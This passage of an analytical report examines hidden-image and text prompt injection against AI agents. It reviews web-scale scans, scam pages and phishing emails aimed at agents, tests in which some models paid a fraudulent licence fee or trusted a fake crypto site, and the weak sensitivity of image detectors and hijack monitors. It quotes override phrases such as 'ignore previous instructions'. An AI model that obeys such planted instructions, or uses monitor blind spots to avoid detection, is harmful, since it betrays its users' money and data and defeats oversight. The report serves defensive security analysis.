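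Paying a bounty is fairly good evidence that a company accepted the finding. But when the company publishes nothing, users can't tell whether they need to update, and other researchers don't know which version to retest.

The researchers who discovered these attacks could have retested their images every few months and published the results, and anyone who still has an attack image could do so now. This would take little effort and help show whether the product had improved. If an old image stopped working, that alone wouldn't show that the product was fixed, because a small change in resizing can break an old image while leaving the product open to a new one.

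### What developers publish about their own tests

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test their models against prompt injection and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. For hidden images, the useful figure would be the success rate of instructions in pictures, reported separately from the rate for instructions in text. Hyrax (2026) wrote in a July company blog post about Ghostcommit that no vendor published refusal rates for instructions embedded in images.

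An overall success rate doesn't show how well a model resists image attacks. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 injection attempts, 950 with text and 50 with images. The overall rate would be 5% if every image attack succeeded and every text attack failed, but it would also be 5% if 5% of each kind succeeded. In the first case, anyone whose agent works from screenshots would be highly vulnerable.

The Ghostcommit results are also a reason to report figures separately for each product, because a test of the bare model wouldn't have predicted them. Screenshots that an agent takes on its own and pictures that a user uploads need separate figures as well.

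Developers have some reason to withhold a detailed breakdown, since it would show attackers where to concentrate. But developers could publish rates by type of input without publishing the images, and customers could then compare products on a risk they currently have to guess at.

### Why a low success rate may not be low enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

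$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. An attacker can buy access to the same product, test images in private and release only one that works, so the victim never encounters the failures. An image in a public repository also has a new chance to work whenever another agent opens it.

But attempts usually aren't independent, and the formula can greatly exaggerate the danger. Chen and colleagues' first attempt worked in 4% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.7. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, 100 attempts would have succeeded in about 98% of tasks. Their search allowed up to 1,600 attempts per task and improved the wording along the way, but it succeeded in only 47%. Some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts helped little on those.

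An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every agent fails one time in a hundred, or that one agent in a hundred fails every time. In the first case, repeated attempts would eventually break almost any agent. In the second, they would be useless against 99% of agents, though an attacker who didn't care who the victim was could try the same image on many people's agents.

A measured success rate also applies only to the attacks that were tested. Chen and colleagues raised the average success of a single attempt from 8.7% to 31.7% on the same models, without any search, by having the image specify the reply they wanted. A developer that tested only the older wording would have published a figure less than a third of what an attacker could achieve with the newer one.

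So a developer's test is most useful when it measures the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts and lets the attacker adapt between attempts. The harm a successful attack can do matters just as much. An agent that follows the hidden instructions in 1% of malicious images but can't send data anywhere without approval is probably safer than one that follows them in 0.1% and can email anyone.

### When a demonstration gets recorded as an attack

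In a laboratory study, the researchers often choose the model, the software around it and its permissions, and any of these may be less secure than what people use. In a product test, the vendor has made most of those choices. Trail of Bits' calendar theft can't be attributed to a poorly secured test agent, because Google's software shrank the picture, Google's model followed the instructions in the text, and a connector that people could install sent the data.

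But the researchers made the picture and uploaded it themselves, so they didn't have to get it in front of a stranger's agent at the right moment. Without success rates for Gemini CLI or Comet, it is also hard to say how often the attacks would work on people with other settings, tasks and later versions of the software. The demonstrations don't show whether any criminal has tried the same thing.

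People who compile lists of incidents don't always keep this distinction. NSFOCUS, a security company, published its account of Ghostcommit as an "AI Security Incident Case", although the account describes a technique that researchers disclosed. Rankiteo, a site that rates companies' security, recorded Ghostcommit in *CodeRabbit and GitHub* as a "Cyber Attack" with a severity of 85 and "customers data leaks", and listed the university's research group as the threat actor. The same record gives the status of the investigation as a demonstrated proof of concept. A count of incidents based on such records would include Ghostcommit as a data breach.

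## What attacks on agents have been found in the wild, and did any use images?

Website owners and scammers have been planting instructions for AI systems in live web pages since at least late 2024, and in emails since at least September 2025. Security researchers have documented thousands of these attempts, and nearly all are text. The closest to a hidden image is a scam page whose code drew its instructions as pixels. The researchers who found that page knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had fooled a working AI system.

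### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made the most thorough public count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They took about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched it for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They also ran targeted queries on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

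The searches produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers used software to group similar matches and discarded tutorials, news articles and other pages that only quoted such phrases. This left 15,387 instructions actually addressed to an AI system.

Only 12,075 of these came from the 1.2 billion addresses, so the other 3,312 can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million, across just 285 hosts. An agent that visited pages at random would hardly ever encounter one, but real agents don't browse at random. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and higher in some categories, including job listings and shopping.

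The table shows what the instructions were for. Some served more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Instances |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
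| Stealing information | 13 |

Most of these instructions are aimed at programs that copy websites' content. The sites' own operators placed 78.4% of them, and the most common, with 3,504 instances, was an instruction to return random numbers. A request that AI companies not train on a page is hardly an attack, so 15,387 is far too high a count of attempted attacks in the wild. The 13 attempts to steal information clearly belong in that count, as do some of the 157 instructions containing damaging commands, such as one to delete a database, although many of those may be jokes.

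About 70% of the instructions were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends with the page. An agent that works only from screenshots could not have encountered them.

### How often did models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They picked 100 different instructions at random, gave 13 models the page containing each one in four formats, and asked for a summary. A person checked every reply from the 5,200 trials.

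| Models | Trials | Obeyed the instruction | Pointed it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The study's headline figure of "up to 8%" applies to small models that received the page as plain text, or about 24 of 300 trials. Across all 5,200 trials, models followed the injected instructions 81 times, or 1.6%. In six cases, a model identified the instruction as an injection but still followed it.

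Models obeyed in 3.9% of trials when they received the page as plain text, but in only 1.1% when they received its code or a structured snapshot of it. The researchers attribute this to the conversion to plain text, which removes the signs that someone had hidden the instruction. The rate fell to 0.2% when models received everything the server had sent, but this overstates their resistance, because about a quarter of those trials produced no usable answer. The input was too long for some models.

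These trials don't show that anyone was harmed. The models had no tools, so an attack could only make them write a bad summary. The rates are also for crude attacks. Most of the instructions were fixed lines that nobody had tuned to a particular model. The wording that Chen and colleagues refined by trial and error worked far more often on much stronger models.

### Google found pranks and a rising trend

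In April 2026, Google published the results of a similar search by its threat intelligence teams, covering several Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. The teams used software to find known phrases and Google's Gemini model to check whether each one was out of place on its page, then reviewed what remained by hand.

Google sorted most of the results into these groups:

- pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone
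- guidance from site owners about what a summary should include
- attempts to make assistants recommend one business over others, at least one of which seemed to come from an automated marketing tool
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- a small number of attempts to steal data
- commands to delete everything on the user's machine.

The last two groups look malicious, but Google thought that most of the people responsible were experimenting or playing pranks. Its search found attempted attacks but no victims. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and it considered the deletion commands unlikely to work.

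Google also repeated the scan on different snapshots and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This widely repeated figure is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the underlying counts. The rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If Google counted pages, a single site that added the same line to all its pages could account for much of the increase, given how few hosts produced the instructions in the other study. An increase is plausible, but I would not rely much on its reported size.

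### Pages built to cost somebody money

Unit 42 drew a more alarming conclusion than Google. In March 2026, its *Fooling AI Agents* described injections that the company's monitoring had found on live sites, and said that attackers were "actively" weaponising the technique. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such pages, while Google sells AI agents and might prefer a calmer picture. Both found many jokes and a few serious attempts, so their evidence conflicts less than their tone does.

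The instructions in the twelve numbered cases vary widely. One was for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another was to buy a pair of running shoes, and another was to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 graded each case by the action requested because it had little information about which methods work. An instruction for an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if the page's owner meant it as a joke. The most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data, at 14.2%. Unit 42 gave these shares without a total, so they could be based on dozens of pages or thousands.

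The strongest case of an attempted attack in the wild is a page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. It advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and its "Buy Now" button led to a checkout. The page also contained 24 injection attempts, most of them variations on a command for an AI ad checker to approve the advertisement. Labels in the code identified them by layer and method. A prank would not need a checkout, so this was almost certainly a real scammer trying to get past a real safeguard. Unit 42 said it knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad checker in use.

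A month later, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, described ten more live pages. Sewani wrote that in every case "a real-world action executes", but the only evidence is the planted text, which doesn't show that any agent obeyed it.

Some of the ten also look less sinister than Sewani suggested. One page asked AI assistants for a secret API key, but also told them not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is hidden text that players have to find, so the page may well have been a puzzle whose author wanted to stop people from solving it with AI. Another page carried a fake Anthropic control code under the label "AI funnies". Sewani read the label as cover for an attack, but a joke is the simpler explanation. The pages that asked for money, including one with a donation link, are harder to see as harmless.

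The most developed scam was one of two campaigns that Zscaler described in the summer of 2026. The attacker built a website that looked like documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. An agent looking for help with a coding error could land there and find hidden instructions to fix the error by buying a $3 licence, by card or with about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the site displayed a fake licence key. The same attacker had ten code repositories on GitHub that linked to similar websites. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the small price might be deliberate, since it could avoid fraud alerts and fit within an agent's spending limit.

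In this case it was possible to check for victims, because payments to an Ethereum wallet are public. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the website asked for, and Zscaler suspected that they came from earlier attacks. There could still have been victims who paid by card, since those payments would not appear in the wallet. Even a payment of the right size would not have proved that an agent made it, because the website also showed its demand to human visitors.

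Zscaler then tested its own agent on the website, giving it payment tools and no spending limit, but no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler called this "measurable real-world impact", but it is better described as a laboratory test with genuine attack material, since no agent other than Zscaler's is known to have paid. The test does show that the scam could have worked on a carelessly configured agent, which is more than the other web studies established.

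The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to treat the fake address as the official one. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. When Zscaler left out the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in another. This campaign also has no known victims.

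Adding these reports together would count some pages twice. Unit 42's list includes the page with the $5,000 instruction, which Sewani also lists, and the running-shoe site, which Zscaler also lists.

### Emails with a second reader

The email attacks are easier to classify, because the messages were already fraudulent before anyone added instructions for an AI system.

The early targets were security filters, which aren't agents, though a filter that wrongly passes an email can do real damage. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email of 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. Its hidden text told any language model checking the email to classify it as "benign". The security company StrongestLayer reported it as an attack on scanners, so it counts as an attempt. In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial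 prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attacks of this type made up almost all the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in the wild.

By October, some attackers were targeting the AI assistants that people use to manage their inboxes. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to stolen credentials or malware, along with hidden instructions that could make an assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino named no victim.

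*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October, in which the attackers sought an action rather than a favourable summary. They emailed mostly financial controllers, demanding around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company and offering a discount that was about to expire. Each email also contained an instruction, in characters that mail programs don't display, to forward the email and its PDF to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's own organisation.

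The plan makes sense as fraud because an invoice from the financial controller's mailbox looks more trustworthy than one from a stranger, and forwarding email is a routine task that an assistant might have permission to do. Sublime Security tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised it and advised the user to report the email. Trent lists no case in which a model forwarded the invoice. Sublime's account, published on 26 October, accurately describes the campaign as "aimed at" email agents, since it was an attempt with no known victim.

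Invisible characters alone don't show that someone is attacking an AI system. Microsoft (2026) set up a detector for them while looking for prompt injection in email. An early version matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. Matches from an improved version jumped on 9 February 2026, but the emails were finance-themed phishing that used the characters to confuse ordinary spam filters.

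Criminals also seem to want to make injection easier. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to target AI agents. This does not show that anyone has attempted an attack with such tools or been harmed by one. The tools would matter because Google had found in April that attackers were not yet using published research at scale, and a ready-made tool would remove much of the work of doing so.

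### Did any of them use images?

The military-glasses page comes closest to an image attack. One of its many injection attempts used a canvas, an area of a web page on which a script can draw. Text on a canvas consists of coloured pixels, so a program that collects only the page's text won't find it there. Unit 42 noted that some AI-based scrapers could still extract it with text-recognition software.

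Whether this was a hidden-image attack depends on how strictly one defines the term. It was an attempt in the wild in the sense that the page was a live scam and its pixels contained an instruction that the attacker meant people to overlook. But the attacker didn't alter a photograph or compute a perturbation, and the target was an ad checker, which may not have processed images at all. If the script kept the canvas out of view, an agent's screenshot wouldn't have included the text. The page also repeated its command in so many other forms that an ad checker's approval would not have shown that the canvas caused it.

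Faint text on ordinary web pages is another borderline case. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,397 instructions in a colour too close to the background's. An agent that takes a screenshot may receive these words as faint lettering in a picture, much like the pale blue text that Chaikin and Sahib used against Comet. Some of these instructions could therefore work as hidden images without anyone having intended it.

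It is unclear how many of the instructions a model could read in a screenshot without a person noticing them. The researchers counted any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1, which ranges from invisible white on white to grey lettering that many people could read. Only text between those extremes would be hidden from a person but readable by a model. Many of the instructions were also tiny or covered by other parts of the page, so they would not appear in a screenshot.

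The table places these cases on the ladder, along with some that are easy to mistake for image attacks.

| Case | Did pixels carry the instruction? | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Text drawn on a canvas in an advertising scam (Unit 42) | Yes | Attempt in the wild |
| Faint text on live web pages (Khodayari and colleagues) | Only for agents that use screenshots | Attempt in the wild, where the aim was hostile |
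| Text in the code of an SVG image on the scam page (Unit 42) | No | Attempt in the wild, using text |
| Text inside the HTML tag for a picture, one instance (Khodayari and colleagues) | No | Attempt in the wild at most, using text |
| Ghostcommit's image in a code project | Yes, in plain lettering | Demonstration on a product |
| The image sent to an OpenClaw agent | Yes, with no claim that people would miss it | Demonstration on a product |

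SVG is an image format that stores a picture as code, so a file can contain sentences that never appear in the picture. The scam page hid text this way. LANDFALL's image files don't belong in the table because that attack needed no AI model.

None of the cases in the table is a confirmed exploitation, and none involves an adversarial perturbation placed by an attacker. This finding applies only to these reports. Khodayari and colleagues and Google searched only text, so they would have missed an instruction inside a photograph. None of the web studies took its cases from the AI Incident Database, the case studies in MITRE ATLAS or the threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish, so the web studies don't show whether any of those sources records an image attack.

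### What people meant when they said that no cases were known

Scientific American's statement from September 2025 is the one that most directly concerns altered images. It predates Unit 42's report of the military-glasses page, which came three months later, and the demonstrations on Comet, InkJect's targets and OpenClaw, so anyone who repeats it now should give its date.

Later statements are narrower than a summary may suggest. In March 2026, Unit 42 wrote that it knew of no confirmed successful attacks on AI ad checkers. In April, Google said it had seen few advanced attacks in text on public web pages.

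The MITRE ATLAS rating is more ambiguous. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB still listed the technique that covers both hidden images and text that matches its background colour as "demonstrated", not "realized". Unit 42 had published an example of such text from a working scam two months earlier. Either the rating was out of date or ATLAS did not count an attempt without a known victim as an incident. Either way, an attempt with a hidden image could have been public without changing the rating.

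## Does the absence of reported cases show that the attack is not in use?

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody is using hidden images, because the people who searched the web for prompt injections were looking for text.

### What the searches could have found

Google's text search could not have found an instruction that existed only in a picture's pixels. It also left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips websites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google said that people had observed prompt injections on social media, but it left those for a later study. The gap matters because a social media post is one of the two places where Aichberger and colleagues put their altered images.

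Khodayari and colleagues acknowledged that their method "does not capture multimodal injections" and may therefore understate the risk to agents that work from screenshots. They considered using machine-learning detectors on the text but found that these needed too much computing power for more than a billion pages, and checking every picture would have needed far more. Their method could also miss a site that shows its attack only to visitors it recognises as AI agents, since an ordinary crawler would receive a clean page.

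*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer study led from the browser company Perplexity, collected suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A language-model classifier and 25 text patterns picked out about 1.15 million candidates. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three models vote on each page, which left 58,036 pages with a probable injection.

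The researchers sorted the injections they kept into 18 locations, including comments, emails, hidden form fields and image descriptions, but not the pixels of an image. They kept an injection only if it appeared in the page's code, in two text versions of the page and in a screenshot. This rule would have excluded any instruction that existed only in an image, however often the agent encountered it.

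### How well do detectors find altered images?

Someone could run a detector on the pictures themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five image detectors on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark first released in October 2025. They also combined the five, counting an image as malicious if any one detector flagged it. *SnapGuard*, a later detector tested on much the same material, looks for unusually smooth areas of a screenshot and reverses the contrast of near-white areas to recover faint text.

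| Material | GPT-4o alone | Five detectors combined | SnapGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed product pictures | 3% flagged | 29% | 75% |
| Screenshots containing those pictures | 0% | 12% | 13% |
| Screenshots of pages perturbed by WebInject | 0% | 13% | 53% |
| Screenshots with added text, forms or pop-ups | 75–94% | 84–100% | 70–82% |
| Harmless pictures (false alarms) | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless screenshots (false alarms) | 0.3% | 17% | 14% |

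In a WebInject attack, a website's owner perturbs the pixels of the page. The combined detectors flagged 13% of WebInject screenshots and 17% of harmless ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a screenshot was harmless. SnapGuard did much better on WebInject, but it was no better than guessing on screenshots that contained a perturbed product picture.

Faint lettering may be easier to catch. The most similar attack in the benchmark, EIA, adds page elements at low opacity, and the combined detectors flagged 84% of those screenshots. The BrowseSafe++ team also trained a small screenshot detector that scored 93.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and wrongly flagged 6.1% of harmless pages. It was trained and tested only on written injections, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would detect perturbations.

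Perturbations can be detected in at least some cases. The detector in *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) caught 99.97% of successful attacks of one known type, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images. The attacks targeted CLIP, a model that matches pictures with labels, rather than an agent. The researchers trained the detector on attacks made by the same method, against the same model and with the same limit on pixel changes as the test attacks, and the attacker didn't try to evade it. An agent's vendor could perhaps train a similar detector for known attacks on its own model, but the result doesn't show that a detector would work as well on an unfamiliar attack against a different model.

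### How much does finding nothing rule out?

Suppose that a reviewer checks $n$ sessions, chosen at random from everything an agent does, and finds no hijacking. Let $p$ be the true share of sessions that a hidden image hijacked, and $s$ the review's sensitivity, meaning the share of such hijackings that it would catch. The chance of finding nothing is $(1-ps)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

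$$(1-ps)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n\,s}$$

The inputs in this table are illustrative, since nobody has published a review of this kind for images.

| Sessions reviewed | Sensitivity | Upper limit on the hijacking rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any number | 0% | No limit |

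A limit of 0.3% may sound reassuring, but for a product with a million sessions a day it would allow 3,000 hijackings daily.

The last row describes the web searches. Khodayari and colleagues covered 1.2 billion addresses, which gives a very good idea of how common certain written phrases are. Their search could not detect instructions in pixels, so covering ten times as many addresses would not have helped to find them.

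The relevant sensitivity is that of the whole review, including the person who checks the alarms. If a detector flags 13% of attacked screenshots and the person recognises half of those as attacks, the overall sensitivity is 6.5%, and 10,000 clean results are consistent with an attack rate of up to about 0.46%. The person may recognise fewer than half, because a perturbed photograph looks like an ordinary one and the natural response is to dismiss the alarm.

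There would also be many false alarms to dismiss. At SnapGuard's false-alarm rate of 14% per screenshot, a harmless session of 20 screenshots would have about a 95% chance of raising at least one if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since screenshots from one session look alike, but dismissing false alarms would still take a lot of work.

### Who would notice?

Users may not notice an attack, because people give tasks to agents so that they don't have to watch. In the AgentHijack experiments, one agent copied a file for the attacker and then finished the installation its user had asked for. Han and colleagues made shopping agents choose one suitable listing over another, and a customer who received a reasonable product would have no reason to complain.

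Even a user who looked might see nothing wrong. *MIRAGE* reports a study in which 30 people each compared ten pairs of screenshots and chose the one in each pair that seemed malicious. One screenshot contained MIRAGE's hidden image and the other contained a rival attack, often a more conspicuous one. People picked the MIRAGE screenshot only 8 times. This shows that MIRAGE is relatively discreet, but not that people would overlook it on its own.

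The victim's computer records may not help much either. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a study of agents on shared research computers, describes an agent that is asked to diagnose a failed job in one project and reads a poisoned log file. If the log leads it to open files from another project that the user is also allowed to read, the system "may record nothing more than permitted activity by that user". The same would apply if the instruction had arrived in an image. An investigator would need to know what the agent had been asked to do and have the image it processed.

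The vendor of a hosted agent is better placed to detect attacks, because the screenshots and the model's output pass through its servers. For text injections, checking old sessions again with a model could uncover many attacks. BrowseSafe++ tested 15 models and found that in 74% of the cases where a model had followed an injection, the same model flagged the page as an attack when asked separately. There is no comparable figure for hidden images.

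A vendor could instead search for suspicious actions, without having to recognise the image. But real hijackings are probably rare, and when attacks are rare, false alerts can far outnumber true ones. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that work from records of an agent's tool calls. One scored a respectable 0.879 on a standard measure, where guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, it would raise about 2,500 false alerts for every true one at the same error rates, and few companies would pay people to read them.

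None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of sessions did better than guessing on another. A ready-made monitor, which uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, transferred well. But at a 2% attack rate, about nine in ten alerts from the version that ran on an open model would have been false.

Agents built on open-weight models are the most likely targets of computed perturbations, and they may have no vendor monitoring them. Many run on their owners' machines, where people are least likely to keep and review the screenshots.

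### Who would have to report it?

A vendor that found a case would have reasons not to publish it, since doing so could alarm customers and help other attackers. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have already paid for reports of text attacks on their agents without publicising the flaws. But Perplexity's part in BrowseSafe++ shows that a company will sometimes publish what its agent has encountered, at least when it also has a defence to present.

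Two state laws on advanced AI might seem to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most computationally expensive models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds of incident:

- tampering with a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury
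- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that leaked one person's calendar or made an unwanted purchase would fall far short. A hijacking that injured someone might qualify as loss of control, though it is debatable whether a model that obeys an outsider's instruction is out of control in the legal sense.

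New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it would probably not cover an ordinary hijacking either. Both laws require the model's developer to report, but that developer may not be the company that sells the agent and may never learn of the incident. California also exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, so even a reportable case might not become public in a recognisable form.

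Data-breach laws are more likely to apply, because many require an organisation to notify people whose personal data has leaked. But the notice mainly has to describe what was exposed, so the organisation could truthfully report "unauthorised access" without saying that an agent had followed instructions in an image.

Insurers may learn of losses that the press never reports, since a business has to describe an incident to claim for it. But an insurer mostly needs to know whether the policy covers the loss, and may settle a claim for a fraudulent payment without working out why the AI agent made it. Insurers also rarely publish individual claims.

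### How far should the silence change anyone's mind?

Let $\pi$ be the probability that someone would have given to hidden-image attacks being in use before considering the lack of reports. Let $d$ be the chance that, if they were in use, somebody would have noticed and said so publicly by now. Assuming that nobody would have published a convincing false report, Bayes' rule gives the probability after silence:

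$$P(\text{in use}\mid\text{no reports})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

This example starts with a 30% probability that the attack is in use, a figure chosen only for illustration. If use would be noticed and reported 20% of the time, the absence of reported cases lowers that probability to about 26%. If use would be noticed and reported 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 4%. People who agree that no cases have been reported can therefore reasonably disagree about what this means, mostly because they disagree about $d$, the probability that use would be noticed and reported.

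The best argument for a high $d$ is that an attacker who has found a profitable method will use it again, sell it or be copied. One theft might go unnoticed, but every further use gives someone another chance to catch it. If each incident independently had a 1% chance of leading to a public report, 300 incidents would produce at least one report about 95% of the time.

Attackers who inject text reuse templates. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions in their collection. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. An attacker who used a different image each time would still need a payment account or server to receive the stolen money or data, and using the same one many times would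 leave evidence.

The absence of reported cases is a good reason to doubt that a large, profitable campaign against ordinary users has been running for long, but it is much weaker evidence against a handful of targeted attacks or a campaign that began recently.

Inferring from the lack of reports that the attack is not in use also assumes that each incident has an independent chance of being detected. If investigators don't keep the images that agents process, or don't think to examine them, they will miss later cases for the same reason they missed the first. They might find the payment account and attribute the loss to a stolen password.

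Text injections offer a rough check on how often successful attacks are publicly reported. The BrowseSafe++ researchers replayed real injections, unchanged, against seven agents, which carried out the attacker's goal in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. If unprotected agents had read each of the 58,036 suspicious pages once, those rates would imply roughly 280 to 2,300 successes. The published accounts of injections on live web pages identify no confirmed victims. This gap suggests that an agent can follow an attacker's instructions without anyone reporting it publicly, but it isn't evidence of hundreds of hidden thefts, because many of the successes would only have spoiled an answer.

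Even a serious attack can go unreported for a long time. LANDFALL, spyware sent in picture files, was not publicly reported until Unit 42 described it about 16 months after the date of the earliest known file. Investigators could at least recognise the spyware in those files afterwards, whereas a perturbed wallpaper would contain no spyware to find.

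## How many agents could a hidden image reach, and would attackers choose it?

Even without a reported case, we can estimate how many agents one hidden image could hijack. The estimate depends heavily on what share of agents run a model that the image works on. In the example below, a million page views lead to about 4 hijacks if 2% of agents run such a model, and about 162 if 80% do.

### The estimate

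The expected number of hijacks, $H$, is a product of five numbers:

$$H = V\times a\times m\times d\times e$$

where $V$ is the number of views of the page that carries the image, $a$ the share of those views that come from agents, and $m$ the share of those agents that run a susceptible model. $d$ is the share of the remaining cases in which the image appears on screen in a way that lets the attack work, and $e$ is the end-to-end success rate after that. With illustrative inputs,

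$$1{,}000{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.02\times 0.10\times 0.203\approx 4$$

The 20.3% is the average that Liu and colleagues measured in AgentHijack. The other four inputs are assumptions. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Alternative | Hijacks with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of views by agents | 1% (assumed) | 0.2% (measured) | 0.8 |
| Share of agents on a susceptible model | 2% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) | 162 |
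| Share suitably displayed | 10% (assumed) | 1% or 50% (assumed) | 0.4 or 20 |
| End-to-end success | 20.3% (measured average) | 0% or 55.8% (measured, for the least and most vulnerable model) | 0 or 11 |

The assumed 1% is probably too high for an average website today. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days and found that 0.2% were AI agents browsing for a person, or 0.35% after removing other bots. The low figure is more credible because Packer's company sells agent detection and would gain from a higher one. But the count may have missed some agents that work inside the user's own browser, since they can look much like the user.

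Larger figures in the press usually count something other than agents. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026), for example, is about bots that harvest content. Putting 13% into the formula would give 53 hijacks, but most of the programs counted as hijacked would be ones that only copy pages.

The average also doesn't show which pages agents visit. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reported data from the company HUMAN Security showing that 85% of agents' requests in October went to product and search pages. An altered product picture would therefore reach more agents per million views than an altered wallpaper.

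The same data help estimate the share of susceptible models. Agents from Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the requests, including 59% from Meta's Muse alone. Perplexity's Comet sent 3.6%, which leaves about 7% for all other agents. If the leading companies keep their models' weights private, an image computed on an open-weight model could work on only part of that 7%, so 2% is a reasonable guess and may be too high. However, the data cover only requests that HUMAN recognised, and agents that people run on their own computers may be harder to recognise.

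The 80% case would require an attack that works on both Meta's and OpenAI's agents. The market is concentrated enough for the 80% case to be possible, but image perturbations rarely transfer to closed models. Faint text might transfer better, but AgentHijack's success rate would not apply to it.

Nobody seems to have measured how often a page would display an image in a way that lets the attack work. The AgentHijack patch measured 700×500 pixels, about a sixth of a 1920×1080 screen, and stopped working when the researchers moved it. Even a 10% chance of suitable display could therefore be too high an estimate for that patch. WebMirage, the attack by Han and colleagues, tolerates movement much better. Assuming a 50% chance of suitable display and their 91.9% success rate, the example gives 92 hijacks, but each would only make the agent click on the attacker's listing.

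Raising the share of susceptible agents from 2% to 80% multiplies the result by 40, and no other change in the table raises it nearly as much. With Packer's figure for agent traffic, the total becomes 0.8 at 2% and 32 at 80%.

These totals are for an image that an attacker spreads widely. If the attacker knew that a certain company's agent ran on an open model and read every picture customers sent, most of the formula would not apply. One image might then succeed about as often as in the laboratory, and hijacking that agent could be worth more than hijacking four strangers' agents.

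### One success in a million

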